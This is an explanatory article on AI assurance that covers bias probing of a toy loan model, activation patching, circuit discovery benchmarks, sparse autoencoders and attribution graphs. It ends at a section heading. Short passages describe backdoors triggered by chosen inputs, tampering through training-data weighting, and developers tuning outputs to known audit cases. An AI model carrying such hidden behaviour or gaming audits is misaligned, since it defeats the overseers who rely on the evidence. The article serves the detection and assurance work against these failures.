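# AI Assurance: Tracing Computation, Probing for Bias and Adversarial Weighting

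## What it means to assure a learned model

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system has a stated property, such as fairness or freedom from tampering, and judging whether that evidence is good enough. The hardest systems to assure are learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. People who rely on these models or are responsible for them need reasons to believe that the models behave as their makers describe.

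The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as "the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems" and traces the word "assurance" to accountancy. This is still the official definition, and the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the same three verbs. In June 2026 the UK's AI minister announced a consortium, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to make AI assurance a recognised profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes the work as assessing whether a system is safe, trustworthy and working as intended throughout its life.

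"Trustworthiness" is a broad term, and engineers tend to want a more precise one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats assurance as justifying a claim that a system will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only at a stated low rate, such as once in a million demands. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job within a defined scope and without unacceptable risk.

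Other organisations fold assurance into risk management. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition used by MITRE, a US research organisation: a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used similar wording in January 2026. Managing risk is different from assurance in the engineers' sense. A bank can manage the risk of an unfair model by capping the size of its loans without knowing whether the model is unfair. Ward and colleagues also reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports and found many inconsistencies in how they defined the same terms. The engineers' sense is the useful one for judging a technical method, because it requires the method to give a reason to believe or disbelieve one particular claim.

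### Claim, evidence and argument

Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance in terms of claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is any observation, measurement or experiment relevant to the claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence makes the claim believable, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on a measurement.

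A bank might claim that its lending model does not discriminate between two groups of applicants. As evidence, it might run 10,000 applications through the model twice, changing only the recorded group, and find that no decision changes. This result supports the claim only if the applications resemble those the bank will receive, the tested model is the one in use, and no other item on the form acts as a proxy. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the decision should not depend). If one group lives mostly in certain postcodes, for example, a model can treat the groups very differently without reading the group field. The test result would then be accurate, but the bank would be wrong to conclude from it that the model does not discriminate.

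For this reason, an assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions, not just a collection of test results. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in particular. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, similarly separates testing, which generates the evidence, from evaluation, which interprets it in context.

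### Where the field came from

*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviews work from 1985 to 2021. By its account, the early methods were mostly for expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, and for simulations, most of them military. Researchers in the 1990s borrowed heavily from software testing. Methods in the early 2000s were largely manual, and work on large data sets and on explaining learned models surged only in the 2010s.

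Batarseh and colleagues found more than 200 papers that present methods and scored each out of ten, with one point per criterion. The scores should be read with some care because two of the ten points go to papers whose authors declare success. Batarseh and colleagues also define assurance very broadly, requiring a system's outcomes to be valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. An assessor would have to break that list into separate claims before collecting any evidence.

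An earlier and more practical survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), defines assurance as generating evidence that machine learning is sufficiently safe for its intended use. It sorts the methods by the stage of a model's life that produces the evidence. In data management, engineers collect, label and clean examples and prepare a separate set for later checks. In model learning, they choose a type of model and fit it to the training examples. In model verification, they measure its error on the separate set and sometimes prove formal properties. In deployment, they connect the model to the rest of the system, monitor it and update it. If the model fails verification, the engineers return to the data or the fitting. A defect found in testing may have entered much earlier, with the data, and evidence about the finished model alone may not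 locate its source.

### A small model and its vocabulary

A loan model small enough to work by hand shows what the parts of a learned model are. It takes an applicant's income and debt, in some fixed unit of money, and the applicant's postcode. It then computes:

- h1 = max(0, income − debt)
- h2 = 1 for a flagged postcode, otherwise 0
- score = h1 − 2 × h2
- decision: approve at a score of 2 or more

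The bank also records the applicant's group, but the model does not use it.

h1 and h2 are called hidden units because they stand between the inputs and the output. A hidden unit's value for one applicant is its activation. The fixed multipliers are the weights, also called parameters: 1 on income, −1 on debt, 1 on h1 and −2 on h2. Activations vary between applicants, but weights stay the same until somebody retrains or edits the model. An applicant with income 5 and debt 2 has h1 = 3. If their postcode is ordinary, the score is 3 and the bank approves. If it is flagged, the score is 1 and the bank refuses. In effect, income must exceed debt by 4 for people in flagged postcodes and by 2 for everyone else.

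Here the weights are round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic. In a real model a training procedure sets them, by searching for values that make the training loss small. The training loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit the examples:

L = a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + aₙℓₙ

Here ℓᵢ is the error on example i, and aᵢ is the example weight, which sets how much that example counts. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Example weights belong to the training data and are separate from the weights inside the model.

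Two records are enough to show how the weight given to training examples affects the weights a model learns. Suppose the weight on h2 is still an unknown, v. Two past applicants both had h1 = 3 and a flagged postcode, and a loan officer approved one and refused the other. Both score 3 + v, which is m = 1 + v above the approval line. A standard loss for yes-or-no decisions is ln(1 + e^−m) for the approved applicant and ln(1 + e^m) for the refused one. If the two examples count equally, the total loss is smallest at m = 0, so v = −1 and both applicants score exactly 2, just enough for approval. If the refusal counts three times as much, the minimum moves to m = −ln 3. Then v is about −2.1, the score drops to about 0.9, and the model refuses both applicants. The change in example weight was enough to produce a rule about postcodes, though nobody wrote one or altered a record.

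### Why a learned model is harder to assure than written software

Engineers of conventional software start with requirements, which describe the effects the system should have in the world. They turn the requirements into a written specification, then turn the specification into code. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers must then verify that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code the requirements don't call for is harmless.

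A learned model gives reviewers little to work with on any of these. The bank's requirement may be "lend to people who will repay", but the training procedure receives a file of past decisions that reflect whatever habits the loan officers had. That file serves as the specification, but it doesn't specify how to treat an applicant unlike anyone in it. The model also has no separate line of code for each rule. In the loan model, a single number, −2, holds the whole postcode rule, so a reviewer can find it. In a large network, the effect of such a rule may come from very many weights, each of which also contributes to other behaviour. A reviewer then can't match individual parts of the network to requirements, or isolate the parts that match none and inspect them for harm.

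Better data would not remove all of this. Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that much of what makes a system fit for its purpose is never written down, including experts' judgement, the reasons behind old decisions, and expectations that a client did not think to mention. Training data contains only faint traces of this knowledge. Shaw also holds that generative AI has a statistical rather than a formal foundation, which limits assurances about its results to probabilities. That applies less directly to the loan model, which always computes the same score for the same applicant. The uncertainty there is about which applicants will apply. Kapusta and colleagues note that retraining, or a shift in the incoming data, can also invalidate a test result that was correct at the time.

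Testing alone would take too long to assure a system whose failure could be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. The tests would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even 1,000 copies running side by side would need more than a century. Aircraft makers reduce the testing needed by examining the design. Someone who is already 95% confident that a system contains no faults can conclude from n failure-free hours that about 10n more are likely. That confidence depends on understanding how the system works to a degree that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present.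 They prefer to surround the learned part with simpler guards that engineers can check, rather than seek evidence about the learned part itself.

A lending model does not need failure rates as low as aviation's. Testing can show much about whether a model meets an error rate of one in a thousand, provided the test cases match the real applicants. It is much worse at finding behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. A backdoor, for example, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and a million ordinary applications may not contain that trigger once. Evidence from inside the model, or from its training data, adds the most in such cases.

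### What an assessor can reach

An assessor's access determines how much of that evidence they can collect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor can reach | Examples of what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the assessor's choice and the resulting outputs | Test sets; manual searches for inputs that cause failures |
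| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (how fast a result changes as a weight or input changes), with freedom to train the model further | Study of internal steps; searches that use gradients; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and on how the developer built the model |

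Definitions of white-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of it, whereas in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) white-box access typically excludes the data. In a "white-box audit", therefore, the auditors may not have examined the training data, which matters a great deal if the concern is that someone corrupted it.

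*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* presents black-box access as the minimum that an auditor should have. The outputs come from the system under audit, the method works whatever is inside, and it is far easier to ask a model the same question many times than to ask a firm's human recruiters. Casper and colleagues agree that such queries are useful but argue that they are not sufficient. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases alone. Casper and colleagues also found that, as of January 2024, outside audits of the leading systems had mostly been limited to black-box access. In September 2025, the UK government still listed lack of access as a barrier to assurance, in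 part because firms may withhold information as commercially confidential.

### Three questions about one model

Someone who doubts one of the loan model's decisions might want to know why the model made it, whether the decision depends on something it should not, or whether anyone has tampered with the model. A different family of methods addresses each question.

Tracing the computation addresses why the model produced its output. An assessor with white-box access follows the activations from input to output and changes some of them to find out which ones the output depends on. This gives a mechanistic explanation, an account of the internal steps that caused the output. For the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 2, the explanation would include h2 and the weight of −2.

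Bias probing tests for improper dependence and needs only black-box access. The assessor sends the model random or randomised inputs and checks whether the outputs vary with something that should make no difference. In the loan model, changing the group field never changes the score, but changing the postcode from ordinary to flagged always lowers it by 2. How much this harms one group depends on where each group lives, which the assessor cannot learn from the model's outputs.

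When checking for tampering, the assessor can weight the training data against the model, or compare models whose data or weights differ, to expose attacks and weak spots. The label "adversarial weighting" for these techniques is not established in the literature. They usually require the weights, the training data or a second model for comparison. If last month's copy of the loan model had 0 where today's has −2, comparing the two would show that something had changed, but the assessor would need the training records to tell whether the cause was an attacker, a new batch of past decisions, or an engineer who made the refusals count three times.

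## Tracing which internal steps cause an output

The older way to explain a model's output is to divide it among the model's inputs. The standard method, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It compares an input x with a baseline input x′, such as a typical applicant, and assigns to input number i the amount

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

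F is the model's output, and the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as input i changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. The amounts for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The loan model shows why the averaging matters. An applicant with income 1, debt 3 and an ordinary postcode scores 0, while a baseline that differs only in having income 5 scores 2. At the applicant's own figures, h1 is at its floor of 0 and a small rise in income changes nothing, so the gradient is 0. That gradient alone would attribute none of the drop to income. Along the line from the baseline to the applicant, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in income of −4 gives −2, which is the whole drop.

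Integrated gradients compares the refused applicant, who has income 5, debt 2 and a flagged postcode, with the same applicant at an ordinary postcode. It assigns −2 to the postcode and nothing to income or debt. That is correct, but the bank could have learned as much by resubmitting the form with a different postcode, and the result doesn't identify the internal step that turned the postcode into a lower score. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues of another limit, which applies to attribution methods that are linear and whose amounts add up to the total. Such methods can sometimes do no better than random guessing when an assessor uses them to infer how a model would respond to a nearby input.

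An assessor usually needs to know the internal step too. Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, a guide from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, gives two reasons to make a system interpretable: to find out what went wrong after a harmful decision, and to predict and prevent the next one. A bank that has found the unit responsible for the refusal can check what else activates it.

### Activation patching

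Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. It takes a pair of inputs and at least three runs.

1. In the clean run, the assessor gives the model an input that produces the behaviour of interest and saves the activations.
2. In the altered run, the assessor gives the model a contrasting input that changes the output. Most papers call this input "corrupted".
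3. In the patched run, the assessor repeats the altered run but overwrites one activation with its clean value. Everything downstream of that activation recomputes.

The normalised effect of the activation is then

effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

An effect of 1 means that restoring this one activation brings back the clean output, and an effect of 0 means that restoring it leaves the output unchanged.

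In the loan model, let both applicants have income 5 and debt 2, and let only the altered one have a flagged postcode.

| Run | h1 | h2 | Score | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| Altered | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Altered, with h2 from the clean run | 3 | 0 | 3 | (3 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 1 |
| Altered, with h1 from the clean run | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0 |

h2 therefore accounts for the entire difference between these two applicants. The zero for h1 means only that h1 has the same value for both, so h1 could still be important to the score.

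An assessor can also patch in the opposite direction, putting an altered activation into the clean run. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the procedure above denoising and this one noising, and show that they measure different things. Suppose the altered applicant has income 3, debt 2 and a flagged postcode, so that h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and the bank refuses. Restoring either unit's clean value alone raises the score to 1, so the bank still refuses. But putting either altered value into the clean run lowers the score from 3 to 1, which turns the approval into a refusal. If the assessor measures the decision, each unit has no effect under denoising and the full effect under noising.

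The two results differ because the units interact, so the effect of one depends on the state of the other. The gap also depends on whether the assessor measures the decision or the score. On the score, each unit accounts for exactly half of the difference in both directions.

### From single activations to circuits

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position. Each head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. When researchers patch, they usually measure the logit difference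 as the output, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

Scoring 144 heads one by one shows which matter but not how they connect. Path patching tests a connection by changing only what one head passes to another, while keeping the first head's other connections at their original values. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) first uses activation patching to score the heads, then path patching to measure how much information passes between pairs. The heads and connections that matter form a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly carries out one task.

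Researchers first traced these steps by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network, patches each connection in turn and removes those that barely affect the output. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

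Patching every connection separately is slow, so later methods estimate the effect from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

estimated effect = (clean activation − altered activation) × gradient

According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, a single forward and backward pass through the model gives the estimates for all connections. For the loan model's score, the estimate is exact because the score is a straight-line function of h1 and h2. In a deep network, the later layers bend the relationship, just as h1 bends at zero, so an estimate from the gradient at one point can be badly wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains that newer versions average the gradient along a path between the two inputs. This applies integrated gradients to internal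 components instead of inputs. The single-gradient version is commonly called edge attribution patching (EAP), and the averaged version is called EAP-IG.

Another approach, the Matryoshka method of Arora and colleagues, learns the ranking by training a score for each component. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, moves the others towards their altered values, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

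### Factual recall and the indirect-object circuit

Two studies from 2022 made patching popular. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues gave a larger version of GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They disrupted the answer by adding random noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered much of the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in those layers are central to recalling facts. They located a region of the network but did not trace the full sequence of steps.

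Wang and colleagues attempted the full sequence in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary", the indirect object. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in several groups. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers push towards the wrong name, and backup name movers contribute more to the output when the main ones are missing.

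To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues compared it with the full model. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) the circuit's when every component outside it has its average value from altered prompts. They used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts, so |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
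- Minimality: the circuit has no idle parts. For every component v there is some subset K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's result.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference but did less well on completeness. A search for the worst subsets found some for which the circuit and the model behaved differently, so the circuit was incomplete.

In a 2026 retest, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced activations with values from individual altered prompts instead of averages. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contributed 1.44 towards the right name when the circuit was intact, but pushed towards the wrong name by 1.08 when it was replaced. A faithfulness score measures the effect of those heads only when the circuit is intact.

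### How well the methods score

Since 2025, researchers have had a common test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, its circuit track covers four models and four kinds of task: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It measures faithfulness as a ratio,

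faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, for the full model N, or for the model with every component patched (∅). A method submits circuits of several sizes, and MIB condenses the results into two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is perfect. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining what the model really does, including when it behaves badly. An assessor therefore mostly needs CMD.

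These are their CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest of the four models, on the private test set.

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

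The methods are close to perfect on the formulaic tasks and clearly worse on the science questions. Averaging the gradient doesn't reliably help on this model, though on the small Qwen-2.5 it cut the error on indirect objects from 0.15 to 0.02. Teams in the shared task improved the results further by combining several methods' scores, or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Arad and colleagues still found that no method was clearly best.

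In September 2026 the Matryoshka method took first place on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average CPR score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score far above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer, like the negative name movers. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that most of Matryoshka's CPR lead over their own method, JuntaLearner, came from such overshoot. They then compared the two methods using 1 − CMD, summed over twelve combinations of model and task, for which a perfect total is 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka 1.0. Matryoshka is thus good at finding parts that can do a task, but poor at matching how strongly the full model prefers the right answer.

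JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets have the largest effect. The paper also introduces two measures that MIB lacks. "Kill" is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched out, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Several established methods had a negative net score on at least one task, meaning that removing the supposed circuit hurt other tasks more, on average, than the one it was meant to explain. Plain activation patching did almost as well as JuntaLearner. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for kill and 0.59 for faithfulness, against 0.64 and 0.59 for exact patching of one head at a time.

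All these scores measure a circuit against the model's behaviour, not against a known correct circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model. Researchers usually use InterpBench instead, a set of small networks each trained to contain a known circuit. The best EAP variant scored 0.81 on InterpBench, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. Circuits may be easier to find in such networks than in real models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 programs from the InterpBench collection, compiled directly into network weights, and found that 99 had practically no interaction between components.

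### Where patching misleads

The result of a patch depends on the altered input. Suppose the clean applicant in the loan model still has income 5, debt 2 and an ordinary postcode, but the altered applicant now differs only in having income 3. The scores are again 3 and 1. Patching h1 now restores the whole difference and patching h2 restores none, the reverse of the earlier result. An auditor who tested only pairs that differ in income alone would never find the postcode rule.

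The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' altered prompts contained three different names, so no name occurred twice. If researchers swap the two original names instead, "John" becomes "Mary" and the repetition remains. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked components by noising with swapped names, all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, fell outside the top 26. With three different names, one of those heads ranks second. Noising and denoising rankings agree much better with swapped names (a rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.51 with three different names), but swapping the names misses part of the mechanism.

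Some researchers set activations to zero or to an average, which avoids having to choose an altered input. The model may never produce such values on real inputs, so its response to them can be hard to interpret. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares both options with a stricter check that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every activation that a small region of inputs can produce.

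Backup components can hide a cause. Suppose the loan model had a third unit, h3, that is 1 when the postcode is flagged and h2 is 0, and is 0 otherwise. The score is now h1 − 2 × h2 − 2 × h3. For the refused applicant, h2 is 1, h3 is 0 and the score is 1, as before. Patching h2 to 0 changes h3 to 1, so the score stays at 1. The normalised effect of h2 is zero, although h2 caused the refusal.

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small work in a similar way. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main ones in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from 2.57 because other heads compensated. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues scored the backup heads higher than the main name movers, at 0.74 against 0.14.

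One remedy is to hold later components at their original values during the patch. In the loan model, fixing h3 at 0 gives h2 its full effect of 1. In GPT-2 small, this method put the main name movers back ahead of the backups (1.16 versus 0.60). But it is not a safe default. When Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues fixed every eligible later head while training JuntaLearner, the resulting circuits scored worse on GPT-2 and Llama.

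Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the assessor must already know which main heads to remove. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than chance.

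Computing time limits how far an assessor can take these methods. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. For the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found that exact patching took 97 minutes on their slowest task, compared with 14 to 16 minutes for JuntaLearner. On smaller models, exact patching took seconds to minutes and was faster than JuntaLearner. Ruling out every possible backup would mean patching every combination of components, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have more than 10⁴³ combinations. Most of the published evidence also comes from models far smaller than those now in commercial use. As late as November 2026, *Beyond Patching* tested a new circuit-finding method on GPT-2 small and one other model of about the same size, and still used the indirect-object circuit as one of its reference answers.

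## Turning internal activity into readable features and text

Patching can show that a component affects an output without showing what its activation represents. In the loan model, h2 is easy to interpret because it is defined as 1 for a flagged postcode and 0 otherwise. A language model's feed-forward blocks contain thousands of hidden units, usually called neurons, that have no such definitions. To interpret a neuron, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example from an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

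### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts.

| Active concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each row is a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. When only one concept is active, its sum is 1 and the other two sums are −0.5, so setting negative sums to zero leaves a nonzero value only for the active concept. A researcher who looks only at neuron 1 can't tell B from C. If A and B are both active, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the sums for A and B each drop to 0.5. Superposition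 therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation and argues that the field misread its classic examples, including one he helped find. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model. The new percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) adds that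 nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the result applies to their unpublished designs. If it does, assessors could study neurons directly and skip many of the methods described below.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. Its input is a vector x of activations from one place in the model, such as the running total after a certain layer at one token. It converts x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

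- f = max(0, Wx + b)
- x̂ = Df + c

Training sets W, b, D and c. Each entry of f is a feature's activation, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction. The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the copy x̂ is from the original x, and the sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for every unit of feature activation.

The three concepts above show why the penalty is necessary. Their directions add up to zero, so an autoencoder could reconstruct concept B perfectly from f = (0, 1, 0) or from f = (1, 2, 1). Only the first correctly shows B as the only active concept. Its penalty is λ, compared with 4λ for the second, so training favors it. But the penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If the directions have a fixed length of 1 and only B is active, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f =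 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature activates at 0.9 and the reconstruction is 10% too small. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but increases the reconstruction error.

In real models, autoencoders' copies of the activations have been poor enough to matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when copies from the best autoencoders of the time replaced the original activations at one layer of a language model, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

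The features come without names, so a researcher labels each one by reading passages that activate it and checking which next tokens it makes more likely. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced software that uses language models to write the labels and tests to score them.

Labels of either kind can be wrong. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, generally found human labels more reliable, but they made many mistakes on features for adding two-digit numbers. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They could catch this because they could test every possible sum, but no one can test every possible input for a feature about harmful requests. Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in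 mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features describes the model's state at one point but not how one state leads to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why autoencoder features are hard to link together. Each feature typically combines many neurons, and each neuron transforms its input nonlinearly, so tracing one feature's effect on another means accounting for all of them. Their alternative, the transcoder, predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so its features replace the neurons' computation instead of describing its result.

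Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs on this idea. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt, with a number for each connection. They start by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with real output y and reconstruction ŷ,

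ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which they write to layer ℓ. The loss again adds a sparsity penalty to the squared reconstruction error. This penalty applies the function tanh, which levels off at 1, to each feature's activation multiplied by the size of its directions. A strongly active feature therefore costs little more than a moderately active one, and training mostly reduces the number of active features.

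The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. A 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When the transcoder replaced every feed-forward block in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only 50% of cases. This was a fairly hard test, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

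Ameisen and colleagues then correct the replacement model for the one prompt under study. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the final output matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

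With attention and a few scaling factors held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another becomes a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the sum over all direct routes from s to t. A feature's total input is the sum of the effects arriving at it, plus any fixed constant, before the threshold that decides whether it activates. The loan model's score works the same way. For the refused applicant, h1 contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and h2 contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, so the score is 1.

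A short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every effect and scale those arriving at each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

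Finally, they test the graph on the original model by suppressing or amplifying a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the usual procedure fixes activations over a range of layers, and features within that range are bound to respond as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

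### From Dallas to Austin

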